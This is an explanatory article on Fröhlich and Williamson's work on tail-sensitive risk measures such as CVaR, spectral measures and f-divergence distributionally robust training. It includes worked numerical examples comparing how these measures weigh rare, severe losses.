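# Robert C. Williamson on tail-sensitive risk measures in machine learning

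## Why an average can hide rare, severe errors

A loss is a number for how bad a single prediction or outcome is, and a risk measure summarises a whole distribution of losses in one number. The simplest risk measure is the average, which most machine-learning systems learn by minimising. A tail-sensitive risk measure puts more weight on the tail of the distribution, which holds the rare, very large losses. Economists, actuaries and financial mathematicians have worked on such measures for decades. Robert C. Williamson and Christian Fröhlich, at the University of Tübingen in Germany, study what happens when these measures replace the average in machine learning, and how an engineer can decide in advance how sensitive a measure should be to extreme losses.

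Williamson's work on risk measures began with fairness. In *Fairness risk measures* (2019), Williamson and Menon asked that a classifier have similar average losses across groups, such as men and women. They showed that the rules they wanted for combining the group losses matched rules already familiar in mathematical finance.

Williamson and Fröhlich then posted two papers in 2022. *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2022), a long general treatment from June, connects financial risk measures to imprecise probability, a family of theories in which an event may have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2024. *Tailoring to the Tails* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2022), from August, examines how risk measures behave in the tail. They revised it in January 2023, and *Transactions on Machine Learning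 Research* published it that year. Fröhlich's dissertation, *Imprecise Probabilities in Machine Learning* (2025), for which Williamson was a reviewer, covers risk measures and their tail sensitivity in its first part and then imprecise probability more broadly.

### Training on the average

In supervised learning an engineer has inputs X with correct answers Y, a class of candidate models f, and a loss function ℓ that compares each prediction with the correct answer. Expected risk minimization means choosing the model with the smallest average loss:

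minimise E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] over the candidate models f.

E stands for the expectation, or average, which in practice is taken over the training examples. "Risk" here is a technical term for expected loss. Fröhlich and Williamson consider replacing E with another risk measure, R, while keeping the models, the data and the loss function the same.

In a hypothetical example, three models each make one prediction for each of 100 people. Model A gives everyone a loss of 1. Model B gives 98 people a loss of 0.5 and the other two a loss of 25.5. Model C gives 95 people a loss of 0.5 and the other five a loss of 10.5. The average loss is 1 for all three, so they are tied under expected risk minimization. Treating them as equal may be right if the losses are minutes of waiting, but it is much harder to defend if a loss of 25.5 represents a missed cancer.

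### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

Fröhlich and Williamson give two reasons to depart from the average. The first is risk aversion. A risk-averse decision maker will give up some average performance to avoid rare but extreme losses, and would choose model A over model B even if A's losses were 1.1 instead of 1. In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, they mention medicine and robot control as areas where failure can be catastrophic and an unlikely event may kill someone. They claim that different attitudes to a known distribution of losses can all be rational, not only risk aversion, and that expected risk minimization assumes just one of them, risk neutrality.

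The second reason is that a training set is finite and extreme events are rare, so the observed tail may be much lighter than the real one. Suppose that one person in a thousand suffers a disastrous error. A random sample of 100 people will contain no such case about 90 per cent of the time, and its average will then not reflect the error at all. The cautious response, in the words of Fröhlich and Williamson, is "to pretend that the tail is heavier than actually observed."

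Economists call the attitude behind this response ambiguity aversion. They use "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known and "ambiguity" for cases where several probability distributions remain possible. Fröhlich and Williamson illustrate the difference with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. A player names an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single set of probabilities can explain these preferences, because someone who is indifferent between the colours in the second urn is in effect giving each a probability of one half, the same as in the first urn, and so should be indifferent between the urns too.

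The preference makes sense for a person who considers every mixture the second urn might contain and judges each bet by the worst one for that bet. An engineer can train a model the same way, by choosing a set of probability distributions to guard against, called an ambiguity set, and looking for the model with the smallest average loss under the worst distribution in the set. Researchers call this distributionally robust training and often define the set with an f-divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

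Ellsberg's player does not know what is in the urn, whereas the engineer has one definite distribution, the training data, and adds others around it out of distrust. Fröhlich and Williamson call this "hallucinated ambiguity". The engineer may distrust the data because the sample is small, or because the world may change after training, so that new data no longer resemble the training data. Fröhlich and Williamson also question whether a single true distribution always exists, since frequencies in real data can drift over time and a prediction can alter the outcome it was about.

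Someone can hold either attitude without the other. A hospital that knew every patient's loss under models A and B would face no ambiguity, but might still prefer A. An insurer with thousands of policies might care only about average cost and still distrust a small sample. But Fröhlich and Williamson say that, to a first approximation, the same formulas serve for both attitudes.

### Conditional value at risk

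The best-known alternative to the average is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At level α, where α is at least 0 and less than 1, it is the average of the worst 1 − α share of losses. Level 0 gives back the ordinary average, and as α approaches 1 the value approaches the largest possible loss. Written with the quantile function F⁻¹(q), the loss that marks off the lowest share q of the distribution, the definition is

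CVaR_α(X) = 1/(1 − α) · ∫ F⁻¹(q) dq, with q running from α to 1.

At level 0.95, only the five worst-off people out of 100 count. Each of them has a loss of 1 under model A and 10.5 under model C. Under model B, two of them have a loss of 25.5 and three have a loss of 0.5, for a total of 52.5 and an average of 10.5.

| Model | Losses | Average | CVaR at 0.95 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
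| A | 100 people at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 98 at 0.5, 2 at 25.5 | 1 | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| C | 95 at 0.5, 5 at 10.5 | 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

So CVaR at 0.95 shows, as the average could not, that B and C are far worse than A. But it gives B and C the same value, although the worst loss under B is more than twice the worst under C.

A second formula for CVaR shows why:

CVaR_α(X) = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

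Here c is a threshold, and the expectation is the average amount, across everyone, by which losses exceed it. For both B and C the minimum occurs at c = 0.5. Under B, 2 per cent of people have losses 25 above this threshold, and under C, 5 per cent have losses 10 above it. The average excess is 0.5 in both cases, and how it is spread among the people above the threshold does not affect the result. Dividing by 0.05 and adding c gives 10.5 for both.

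Raising the level to 0.98 distinguishes B from C, because only the two worst-off people then count, and CVaR is 25.5 for B against 10.5 for C. But it doesn't distinguish B from a fourth model that gives 99 people a loss of 0.5 and one person a loss of 50.5. That model has an average loss of 1, and its CVaR at 0.98 is also 25.5. Raising the level also excludes more people from the calculation. At 0.98, the third-worst person's loss has no effect as long as it stays below the two worst.

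Fröhlich and Williamson write that researchers had proposed many families of risk measures but had not systematically studied their "fine-grained" tail sensitivity, meaning how strongly each one reacts to very large errors. Their approach starts from the value that a risk measure gives to a loss of 1 occurring with a small probability.

### Four axioms

If the average is to go, something has to limit what may replace it. Both papers take their limits from finance, where Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four axioms in 1999. A risk measure R that satisfies all four is a coherent risk measure. For any uncertain losses X and Y:

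- Positive homogeneity: R(λX) = λR(X) for every number λ ≥ 0. If every loss doubles, the risk doubles.
- Subadditivity: R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y). The risk of two losses taken together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.
- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y with probability 1, then R(X) ≤ R(Y). A model that is at least as good for everyone never counts as riskier.
- Translation equivariance: R(X + c) = R(X) + c for every constant c. Adding the same certain loss to every outcome raises the risk by exactly that amount.

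The average and CVaR both pass all four tests, but the average plus the variance fails monotonicity. An engineer might minimise that sum as a more obvious alternative to CVaR, because variance, the average squared distance from the mean, separates model B (12.25) from model C (4.75). The failure appears when one model gives everyone a loss of 10 and a second gives half the people 10 and the other half 0. The second model is better for half the people and worse for nobody, yet its average plus variance is 5 + 25 = 30, while the first model's is 10. This happens because variance penalises losses below the average as well as losses above it. Fröhlich and Williamson object to variance for this reason, and add that it is not subadditive.

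The axioms were first justified by financial arguments. Subadditivity means that a bank gets no penalty for diversifying, since one holding may offset another, and translation equivariance treats a guaranteed loss like a sum of cash. *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities* defends their use in machine learning on the ground that the same class of functions also arises outside finance. The statistician Peter Walley started from rules about which uncertain losses a rational person would accept, and for bounded losses his conditions are met by exactly the coherent risk measures. Fröhlich and Williamson take this agreement as support for both theories. It is some support, but it does not make every axiom compulsory. Nor do they treat every axiom as compulsory, since an appendix to *Tailoring to the Tails* discusses a risk measure without positive homogeneity and suggests it for reinforcement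 learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

### A worst-case reweighted average

The axioms have a consequence that makes coherent risk measures much easier to picture. Under a technical continuity condition, every coherent risk measure has the form

R(X) = sup E[XZ], with Z ranging over some fixed set of weightings.

The symbol "sup" means the largest value, or the least upper bound where no largest value exists. Each Z multiplies the original probability of each outcome by some factor before the average is taken. Positive homogeneity and subadditivity ensure that R is a supremum of this kind. Monotonicity rules out negative factors, and translation equivariance requires the factors to average 1, so the new weights form a probability distribution. A coherent risk measure is therefore the worst average loss across a set of distributions. The ambiguity-averse engineer was computing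 this quantity, and the risk-averse engineer, who had no doubts about the data, ends up with the same formula.

For CVaR, the set contains every reweighting whose factors lie between 0 and 1/(1 − α). At level 0.95 the upper limit is 20, so each person's weight can rise from 0.01 to at most 0.20. The worst case gives 0.20 to each of the five people with the largest losses and nothing to the other 95. For model C the result is 5 × 0.20 × 10.5 = 10.5. For model B it is (2 × 0.20 × 25.5) + (3 × 0.20 × 0.5) = 10.5.

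The reweighting view also shows how a finite sample limits caution. Reweighting multiplies probabilities, so if the training data contain no disastrous error, the probability of one stays at zero whatever the factors. The method can treat the large losses in the data as more common than they were, which protects against having too few of them in the sample, but it offers much less protection against a kind of failure that the sample missed altogether.

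The cap of 20 also explains the tie between B and C. Under model B, the two worst-off people can take only 40 per cent of the weight between them, so the remaining 60 per cent has to go to people with a loss of 0.5. When no loss is negative, the cap also limits CVaR at 0.95 to 20 times the average, however extreme the tail. Removing the cap would put all the weight on the single worst-off person, and the risk measure would become the largest loss, however rare that loss is. Many sets lie between these two and permit very large factors, but only on very small shares of the population. The average of CVaR at 0.95 and CVaR at 0.98 corresponds to one such set. It is a coherent risk measure, and it equals 18 for model B and 10.5 for model C. Many other mixtures would also separate the two models, and they differ in how fast the factors may grow towards the extreme end of the tail.

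## Building a risk measure from a chosen tail

An engineer could keep mixing CVaRs until model B came out suitably worse than model C, but it would be hard to say why one mixture was better than another. Fröhlich and Williamson start instead from a probability distribution whose tail the engineer chooses, which they call the reference distribution. The construction has four steps:

1. Choose a reference distribution Y with the desired tail.
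2. Sort its values from largest to smallest. This gives the envelope function Y*(t), the value that only a share t of the distribution exceeds.
3. Set φ(t) = 1/Y*(t). This is the fundamental function: the value that the finished risk measure will give to a loss of 1 that occurs with probability t and is otherwise 0.
4. Extend φ from these yes-or-no losses to all losses.

The extension has more than one answer, so two engineers can agree on the tail and still end up with different risk measures.

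### What φ measures

For the average, φ(t) = t. For the largest loss, φ jumps to 1 as soon as t is above 0. For CVaR at level α, φ(t) is t/(1 − α) until it reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. Fröhlich and Williamson consider only risk measures that are law invariant, meaning that they depend on how the losses are distributed and not on who suffers them. This is why φ can depend only on the probability of an event.

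φ is already enough to compare models B and C. Under model B everyone has a loss of 0.5, and 2 per cent of people have 25 more. Under model C, 5 per cent have 10 more. Positive homogeneity and translation equivariance then give

R(B) = 0.5 + 25·φ(0.02) and R(C) = 0.5 + 10·φ(0.05).

The two are equal when φ(0.02) is 0.4 times φ(0.05), as it is for CVaR at 0.95. Any coherent risk measure with a higher ratio ranks B as worse.

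φ also has a meaning as a probability. A coherent risk measure is the worst average across a set of distributions, so φ(t) is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to an event whose original probability is t. In the theory of imprecise probability this is a coherent upper probability. The matching lower probability is 1 − φ(1 − t). If φ(t) = √t, for example, an event with an original probability of 0.5 has an upper probability of 0.71 and a lower probability of 0.29. With an ordinary probability, the two numbers are the same.

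### From a reference distribution to φ

The reciprocal in step 3 follows from the axioms. Suppose that no loss in X is negative, that R(X) is at most 1, and that a share t of people have losses of at least c. Then X is at least as bad as a loss of c for those people and 0 for everyone else. By monotonicity and positive homogeneity, c·φ(t) is at most 1, so c is at most 1/φ(t). The envelope function is therefore an upper bound on losses at each point in the tail when the risk is at most 1.

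A Pareto distribution is a standard model of a heavy tail. Its Y*(t) is t^(−1/2) when the shape parameter is 2, which gives φ(t) = √t. A loss of 1 that affects one person in 10,000 has a value of 0.01, a hundred times its average. Model B has a value of 4.04 and model C has a value of 2.74.

A distribution can serve as a reference only if t·Y*(t) never decreases as t grows. This is because φ(t)/t equals 1/(t·Y*(t)), and for any law-invariant coherent risk measure, φ(t)/t can never rise with t. The ratio φ(t)/t is the largest average factor by which an allowed reweighting can multiply the probabilities within a share t of people, and widening the share can only add people with factors that are no larger.

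The Pareto reference passes because t·t^(−1/2) = √t, which increases with t. An exponential distribution with mean 1 fails because its sorted values are Y*(t) = −log t (natural logarithm), and t·(−log t) rises until t is about 0.37 and then falls back to 0. The resulting φ would assign a risk of 1.44 to a loss of 1 that occurs half the time, although a guaranteed loss of 1 has a risk of only 1.

Fröhlich and Williamson repair this by adding 1 to every value of the reference. Then Y*(t) = 1 − log t, the product t·(1 − log t) increases all the way to t = 1, and

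φ(t) = 1/(1 − log t).

The shift hardly matters in the tail, where the value that one draw in a million exceeds rises only from 13.8 to 14.8. A more general repair is to replace Y*(t) with the average of the largest fraction t of the reference values. Multiplying that average by t gives a running total, which cannot fall as t grows because the reference values are non-negative. For the unshifted exponential, this average equals 1 − log t.

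A smaller problem is that some of the formulas for extending φ need it to be concave, meaning that its slope never increases. √t is concave everywhere, but 1/(1 − log t) is concave only up to t = 0.37. The remedy is to replace φ with the smallest concave function that lies on or above it, which is never more than twice φ. For 1/(1 − log t), the replacement equals φ up to a probability of about 0.17 and then follows a straight line to 1, so the values for rare events don't change. The exponential reference gives model B a risk of 5.59 and model C a risk of 3.00.

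### Limiting the losses or limiting the weights

Both models have a higher risk under the exponential reference than under the Pareto reference, although the exponential has a much lighter tail. The envelope sets how fast losses can grow before the risk exceeds 1, so a heavier reference makes the measure less sensitive to them. The condition on t·Y*(t) also implies that Y*(t) cannot exceed Y*(1)/t. A reference at this limit has Y*(t) = 1/t, a tail so heavy that its average is infinite. It gives φ(t) = t, which makes the risk measure the plain average.

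An engineer can also use the reference to limit the reweighting factors. If the factors, sorted from largest to smallest, may not exceed W*(t), the corresponding choice is φ(t) = t·W*(t). A heavier reference now permits more extreme reweighting, which makes the measure more sensitive. The table compares three references, each used both ways, for a loss of 1 that occurs with a probability of one in a million and so has an average of 0.000001.

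| Reference | φ(t) as a limit on losses | Value | φ(t) as a limit on weights | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, shifted by 1 | 1/(1 − log t) | 0.067 | t(1 − log t) | 0.000015 |
| Pareto, shape 2 | √t | 0.001 | √t | 0.001 |
| Pareto, shape 1.5 (heavier) | t^(2/3) | 0.0001 | t^(1/3) | 0.01 |

Choosing an exponential tail therefore doesn't settle the risk measure until we also choose whether the tail limits losses or weights. Limiting losses gives a very cautious measure, while limiting weights gives one that stays close to the average. For a Pareto reference, this choice makes no difference only when the shape is 2. CVaR limits weights by capping them at 1/(1 − α), so its W*(t) is flat and has no tail.

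### From events to all losses

An ordinary probability determines the average of every loss, because any loss can be built from yes-or-no losses, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Suppose a third of people have a loss of 0, a third have 1 and a third have 2. This is the sum of a loss of 1 for everyone who has at least 1 and another loss of 1 for everyone who has 2. Those two losses average 2/3 and 1/3, so the overall average is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1.

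Coherent risk measures are only subadditive, so φ(2/3) + φ(1/3) is an upper bound on the risk and may exceed it. The risk is below the bound if no single reweighting in the set maximizes the probabilities of both "at least 1" and "exactly 2". Two sets of reweightings can therefore give every event the same upper probability but give different risks for a loss with three possible values.

Fröhlich and Williamson take three families of candidate risk measures from the theory of function spaces, where mathematicians use them to measure the size of a function. Here X*(t) stands for the losses in X sorted from largest to smallest, and no loss is negative.

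**Lorentz.** The Lorentz extension uses one reweighting for everything. The slope of φ, written φ′(t), is the factor for the loss at position t:

Λ(X) = ∫ X*(t)·φ′(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

The total weight on the worst share t is then φ(t) for every t. In the example with three groups, the risk reaches the upper bound. Among all law-invariant coherent risk measures with the same concave φ, this one always gives the largest value. The formula requires φ(t) to approach 0 as t does; otherwise the worst loss receives a fixed extra weight, however rare it is.

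Because φ is concave, its slope is highest for the worst losses, and the result is a weighted average of sorted losses in which worse losses never get less weight. In finance this is called a spectral risk measure. Actuaries reached the same class by replacing the probability of exceeding each loss level with a larger one, φ(P(X > x)), before computing the average. CVaR is spectral, and so is any average of CVaRs, including the mixture of levels 0.95 and 0.98 that separated models B and C.

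**Marcinkiewicz.** A more direct way to use the reference is to ask how far one would have to scale it up to cover the loss. The answer is the largest value of φ(t)·X*(t), but this rule is not subadditive. Take φ(t) = t and a loss of 2 for half the people and 1 for the other half. The rule gives 1. It also gives 1 if the two halves swap places, but the sum of the two losses is 3 for everyone, and the rule gives 3. Replacing X*(t) with the average of the worst share t solves the problem:

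M(X) = sup φ(t)·CVaR at level 1 − t, with t ranging over 0 < t ≤ 1.

This is the smallest extension of φ in the wider class of law-invariant norms, which need not satisfy translation equivariance. It usually fails that axiom itself, because it puts a weight of φ(t) on the worst share t and ignores everyone else, so the weights do not add up to 1. In *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, Fröhlich and Williamson give an adjusted version that assigns the missing weight to the remaining people:

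TM(X) = sup { φ(t)·(average of the worst share t) + (1 − φ(t))·(average of the rest) }, with 0 < t < 1.

They prove that this is the smallest coherent risk measure with the given φ. Any other coherent risk measure with the same φ must contain, for each t, a reweighting that puts a total weight equal to φ(t), or arbitrarily close to it, on some share t of people. By law invariance, those can be the people with the worst losses. Levelling the factors separately inside and outside that share cannot raise the average, and it gives exactly the reweighting in the formula.

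**Orlicz.** This family lies between the other two. The risk is the largest value of E[XZ] over all non-negative factors Z with E[Φ(Z)] ≤ 1, where Φ is a convex function, so large factors bring E[Φ(Z)] to its limit quickly. The fundamental function is φ(t) = t·Φ⁻¹(1/t). For Φ(x) = x², this is √t again, and the risk is the root mean square of the losses, √E[X²]. Orlicz measures also lack translation equivariance. If the engineer modifies Φ so that Φ(1) = 0, which removes any penalty for leaving the probabilities unchanged, and requires the factors to average 1, the result is a coherent risk measure based on an f-divergence.

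### MaxVar and the Dutch risk measure

The function φ(t) = 1 − (1 − t)² = 2t − t² has two well-known extensions. MaxVar is the expected value of the larger of two independent draws from the loss distribution, E[max(X₁, X₂)]. The Dutch risk measure, which comes from insurance, raises every loss below the mean to the mean and then averages the results, giving E[max(X, E[X])].

The two measures agree on a loss that is 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise. The expected maximum of two independent draws is the probability that at least one of them is 1, which is 1 − (1 − t)² = 2t − t². The Dutch measure is the expected value of the larger of the loss and its mean. Here the mean is t, so the larger of the two is 1 with probability t and t otherwise, and its expected value is t + (1 − t)·t = 2t − t².

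MaxVar and the Dutch measure differ on a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1. MaxVar is the expected value of the larger of two draws, which is about 0.667. The Dutch measure replaces the lower half of the losses with 0.5 and leaves unchanged the upper half, which averages 0.75, so it gives 0.625. On the loss with three equal groups, MaxVar gives 1.44, the upper bound, and the Dutch measure gives 1.33.

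Fröhlich and Williamson show that MaxVar is the spectral risk measure for this φ and that the Dutch measure is the adjusted Marcinkiewicz version. Every other law-invariant coherent risk measure with the same φ must therefore give the evenly spread loss a value between the Dutch measure's 0.625 and MaxVar's 0.667. The unadjusted Marcinkiewicz formula gives 0.593. It is not translation equivariant, because adding 1 to every loss raises this value to 1.540 rather than 1.593.

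Some choices of φ leave no gap. The φ of CVaR has only one extension, whichever family one starts from. The φ of a mixture of the average and a single CVaR also belongs to only one law-invariant coherent risk measure.

### Which losses have finite risk

The maximum gap between the extensions depends mainly on the slope of φ at 0, which is the largest factor that the spectral measure applies to the extreme end of the tail. For φ(t) = 2t − t², the slope is 2, so no risk measure with this φ can exceed twice the average of a non-negative loss, and all of them are finite whenever the average is. Fröhlich and Williamson also prove a tighter bound, that MaxVar is at most 4/3 of the Marcinkiewicz value.

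The slope of √t at 0 is infinite, and in this case one risk measure can be finite for a loss while another is infinite. If the loss is the Pareto reference itself, X*(t) = t^(−1/2), the average of its worst share t is 2·t^(−1/2), so the Marcinkiewicz value is 2. The smallest coherent risk measure gives 4, while the root mean square and the spectral value are both infinite. A slightly lighter loss, X*(t) = t^(−1/2)/(2 − log t), has a root mean square of 0.71 but still an infinite spectral value. Each risk measure has its own largest collection of losses on which it stays finite, typically a Lorentz space according to *Wasserstein sensitivity of Risk and Uncertainty Propagation* (2020).

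A training set never produces an infinite risk, because its losses are finite in number and size, so Fröhlich and Williamson treat unbounded tails as an idealisation. But if the Pareto loss is capped at the level that one person in n exceeds, its spectral value still grows with n. The value is 1 + ½·log n, which is 3.3 for n = 100 and 7.9 for n = 1,000,000, whereas the smallest coherent risk measure stays below 4 for every n.

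Fröhlich and Williamson conclude that risk measures with the same φ have approximately the same tail sensitivity, and that choosing φ matters more than choosing among its extensions. The tail sensitivity is exactly the same for losses with two possible values, and nearly the same when φ's slope at 0 is small. They do not recommend one family over the others. Spectral measures have the most support from theories of rational choice but can be difficult to compute. The adjusted Marcinkiewicz measure is easy to compute, but they see little practical motivation for it so far.

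## What the construction says about distributionally robust training

Engineers who train with an f-divergence ambiguity set are already using a tail-sensitive risk measure. They minimise

R(X) = sup { E_Q[X] : D_f(Q, P) ≤ ε }, where D_f(Q, P) = E_P[f(Z)].

P is the distribution of the training data, Q is any distribution whose divergence from P is at most ε, and Z is the factor by which Q multiplies the probability of each outcome. The function f is convex and f(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when Q equals P. Two common choices are f(x) = (x − 1)², which gives the χ² divergence, and f(x) = x log x − x + 1, which gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Fröhlich and Williamson show that f determines the fundamental function φ of the resulting risk measure. An engineer who chooses a divergence therefore also chooses how sensitive the risk measure is to the tail, perhaps without meaning to.

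### How fast the weights can grow

Take an event with original probability t. Multiplying its probability by z uses up t·f(z) of the budget ε, so the rarer the event, the larger z can be. Fröhlich and Williamson obtain an exact formula for one-sided divergences, which they call "Young" divergences. These set f to 0 below 1, so lowering a probability is free. The largest possible factor then solves t·f(z) = ε, and

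φ(t)/t = f⁻¹(ε/t), until φ(t) reaches 1.

A slowly growing f has a fast-growing inverse, so it permits large factors on rare events. The table shows the factors for ε = 1.

| Risk measure | f(x) for x above 1 | Factor at probability 0.01 | Factor at probability 0.0001 | Non-negative losses with finite risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | infinite | 1 | 1 | finite mean |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 0 up to 20, then infinite | 20 | 20 | finite mean |
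| χ² | (x − 1)² | 11 | 101 | finite variance |
| Kullback-Leibler | x log x − x + 1 | about 38 | about 1,570 | exponential or lighter tails |

The ordinary two-sided divergences give nearly the same factors. At a probability of 0.01, the χ² factor is 10.9 instead of 11, and the Kullback-Leibler factor is 36 instead of 38.

The χ² factor grows like 1/√t, as it did for the Pareto reference with shape 2. The Kullback-Leibler factor grows almost as fast as 1/t, so the risk falls slowly as an event becomes rarer. A loss of 1 has a risk of 0.38 if it happens one time in 100, and 0.16 if it happens one time in 10,000. Up to constant factors, this risk, as a function of the event's probability, is the φ that comes from using an exponential reference to limit losses.

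### Which losses have finite risk

The last column of the table follows from the factors. If the ambiguity set contains distributions with much heavier tails than P, the losses must have light tails under P for the worst average to stay finite. Suppose that the probability of a loss above x falls like x^(−γ) under P, and that f grows like x^p. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, a 2025 paper on extreme values, shows that the set then contains distributions under which this probability falls only about as fast as x^(−γ(p−1)/p).

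For χ², p is 2 and the exponent is halved. A tail of x^(−3), which has a finite variance, can become one of about x^(−1.5), which still has a finite mean. A tail of x^(−1.5), which has an infinite variance, can become one of about x^(−0.75), which also has an infinite mean.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is much stricter. A lognormal loss has finite moments of every order, but its Kullback-Leibler risk is infinite for every ε above 0. Fröhlich and Williamson interpret an infinite value to mean that no guaranteed compensation, however large, would make the loss bearable, and that the decision maker would prefer any loss with an exponential tail to it.

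### Models B and C again

CVaR at 0.95 gave models B and C the same value, 10.5, but the ordinary χ² measure separates them. It equals the mean plus √ε standard deviations, as long as no reweighting factor would have to be negative. At ε = 1 this is 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 for model B and 1 + 2.18 = 3.18 for model C. The worst reweighting multiplies the weight of the two worst-off people by 8 for model B, and of the five worst-off by about 5.4 for model C. The ordinary Kullback-Leibler measure at ε = 1 gives 11.2 for model B and 6.1 for model C.

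A coherent risk measure can contain a standard deviation, even though penalties on spread can violate monotonicity. Suppose that 90 per cent of people have a loss of 10 and the rest have 0. The mean plus one standard deviation is 9 + 3 = 12, which is more than the risk of a certain loss of 10. To reach 12, the factor for the people with no loss would have to be negative. The χ² measure does not allow negative factors, so it gives 10.

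### Computing the measure

Searching for the worst Q directly means choosing one factor for every training example. Lagrange duality replaces this search with a minimisation over two numbers, a threshold c and a scale s:

R(X) = inf over c and s > 0 of { c + s·ε + s·E[g((X − c)/s)] }.

Here g(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over x ≥ 0. The scale s is the Lagrange multiplier for the divergence budget, and c keeps the factors averaging 1. For CVaR, the best s shrinks to 0 and the formula becomes the threshold formula given earlier. For fixed c and s, the expression is an ordinary average over the training examples, so gradient descent can minimise it over c, s and the model's parameters together. Fröhlich and Williamson note that this needs only one line of code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Spectral measures take more work, and for those they refer to learning schemes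 that Leqi and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues proposed in 2022.

The slope of g at the solution is the weight that each example receives, which gives another way to compare the divergences:

- CVaR at 0.95 gives a factor of 0 below the threshold and 20 above it.
- χ² gives 1 + (X − c)/(2s), or 0 where that would be negative, so the weight rises in a straight line with the loss.
- Kullback-Leibler gives exp((X − c)/s), so each further s of loss multiplies the weight by e, about 2.7.

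For χ², g(y) is y + y²/4 when y is at least −2, and −1 below that. Fröhlich and Williamson warn that some published tables give y + y²/4 for every y. That version allows negative factors, and in the example above it would return 12.

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, solving for c leaves the minimum over s of s·(ε + log E[exp(X/s)]). If the tail of X is heavier than exponential, E[exp(X/s)] is infinite for every s, so the minimum is infinite for every choice of ε.

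### A matching bound on the tail

A finite risk also limits how often large losses can occur. Let Ψ be a convex increasing function, and let λ be the smallest scale at which E[Ψ(X/λ)] is at most 1. For a non-negative loss, Markov's inequality then gives

P(X ≥ x) ≤ 1/Ψ(x/λ).

With Ψ(x) = x^p, the bound is E[X^p]/x^p. Applying it with p = 2 to the distance from the mean gives Chebyshev's inequality. For model B, this means at most 12.25/24.5², or 2.04 per cent, of people can have a loss 24.5 or more away from the mean. The true share is 2 per cent.

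The function for the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives P(X ≥ x) ≤ exp(1 − x/λ) for x ≥ λ. At x = 10λ, this bound is about 0.012 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for p = 2. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the bound always has the shape of the reference distribution's tail, so an engineer who chooses a reference gets a deviation inequality along with the risk measure. Using the inequality still requires a value for λ, and a sample with too light a tail will make λ too small.

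### What the theory leaves out

Sorting risk measures by the losses on which they are finite is a coarse way to compare them. Two measures are finite on the same losses exactly when each is at most a constant multiple of the other, and the constant can be large. For example, CVaR at 0.95 is between 1 and 20 times the average for any non-negative loss, so CVaR and the average are equivalent in this sense, even though only CVaR distinguishes model A from model B.

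The theory also does not distinguish between ambiguity sets of different sizes. Raising ε from 0.01 to 1 can multiply the risk of a non-negative loss by at most 100, so the two settings count as equivalent. Fröhlich and Williamson acknowledge that ε matters in practice, and they call ε = 1 an extreme choice. At ε = 0.01, the factors for an event with a probability of 0.01 fall to 2 for one-sided χ² and 2.7 for Kullback-Leibler, both far below CVaR's 20. The χ² factor exceeds CVaR's only for events rarer than one in 36,100. With fewer than 36,100 training examples, the factor for CVaR at 0.95 is therefore at least as large as the χ² factor for every event in the data, although χ² is more tail-sensitive in theory.

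The finite-risk classes also depend on the idealisation that tails are unbounded, which Fröhlich and Williamson defend as useful for describing how often extreme events occur. But for a sample of fixed size, the values of φ(t) at probabilities the sample can represent are a better guide than these classes, and those values do depend on ε.

### Estimating the risk from a sample

Fröhlich and Williamson end by conjecturing that more tail-sensitive risk measures are harder to estimate from finite samples, and they ask whether φ determines how quickly an estimate converges. A short calculation suggests that it often does. Suppose the loss is 1 with probability 1/(2n) and 0 otherwise. About 61 per cent of samples of size n contain no loss of 1, and for those samples the estimated risk is 0 while the true risk is φ(1/(2n)). For n = 2,000 and ε = 1, the error is 0.005 for CVaR at 0.95, 0.016 for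 χ² and 0.18 for Kullback-Leibler. As n grows, this error shrinks like 1/n for CVaR, like 1/√n for χ² and only like 1/log n for Kullback-Leibler. The sampling error of a plain average also shrinks like 1/√n, so only Kullback-Leibler stands out as much harder to estimate.

Part of the answer was published before the conjecture. Bartl and Tangpi (2020), in *Non-asymptotic rates for the estimation of risk measures*, studied bounded losses and found that estimates converge more slowly the more a risk measure resembles the largest loss. For CVaR the error shrinks like 1/√n. For some other law-invariant measures, it shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n. They also point out that the estimate is typically too low, which is worse for a cautious engineer than an estimate that is too high.

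The level of CVaR also affects how accurately it can be estimated. According to *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026), the ordinary estimation error of CVaR is of order 1/√(nτ), where n is the number of examples and τ is the share of losses in the tail. At level 0.95, τ is one twentieth, so 10,000 examples give an effective sample size of 500.

The closest result to the conjecture came in April 2026, when Li (2026) proved in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* that for bounded losses the number of examples needed depends on how fast f(x)/x grows. (A φ-divergence is the same as an f-divergence and is unrelated to the fundamental function.) Applied to the three divergences, Li's bounds give a sample size of order 1/error² for CVaR and χ², but one exponential in 1/error for Kullback-Leibler.

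The difference is large even for modest accuracy. When losses lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 1, Li's lower bound implies that any method of estimating the Kullback-Leibler risk from 2,000 examples will be wrong by 0.05 or more at least a quarter of the time for some distribution. With almost 600,000 examples, the same is true for errors of 0.025 or more. If f(x)/x stays bounded, as it does for total variation and Hellinger distance, no sample size is enough for every distribution. Fröhlich and Williamson exclude those divergences from their framework.

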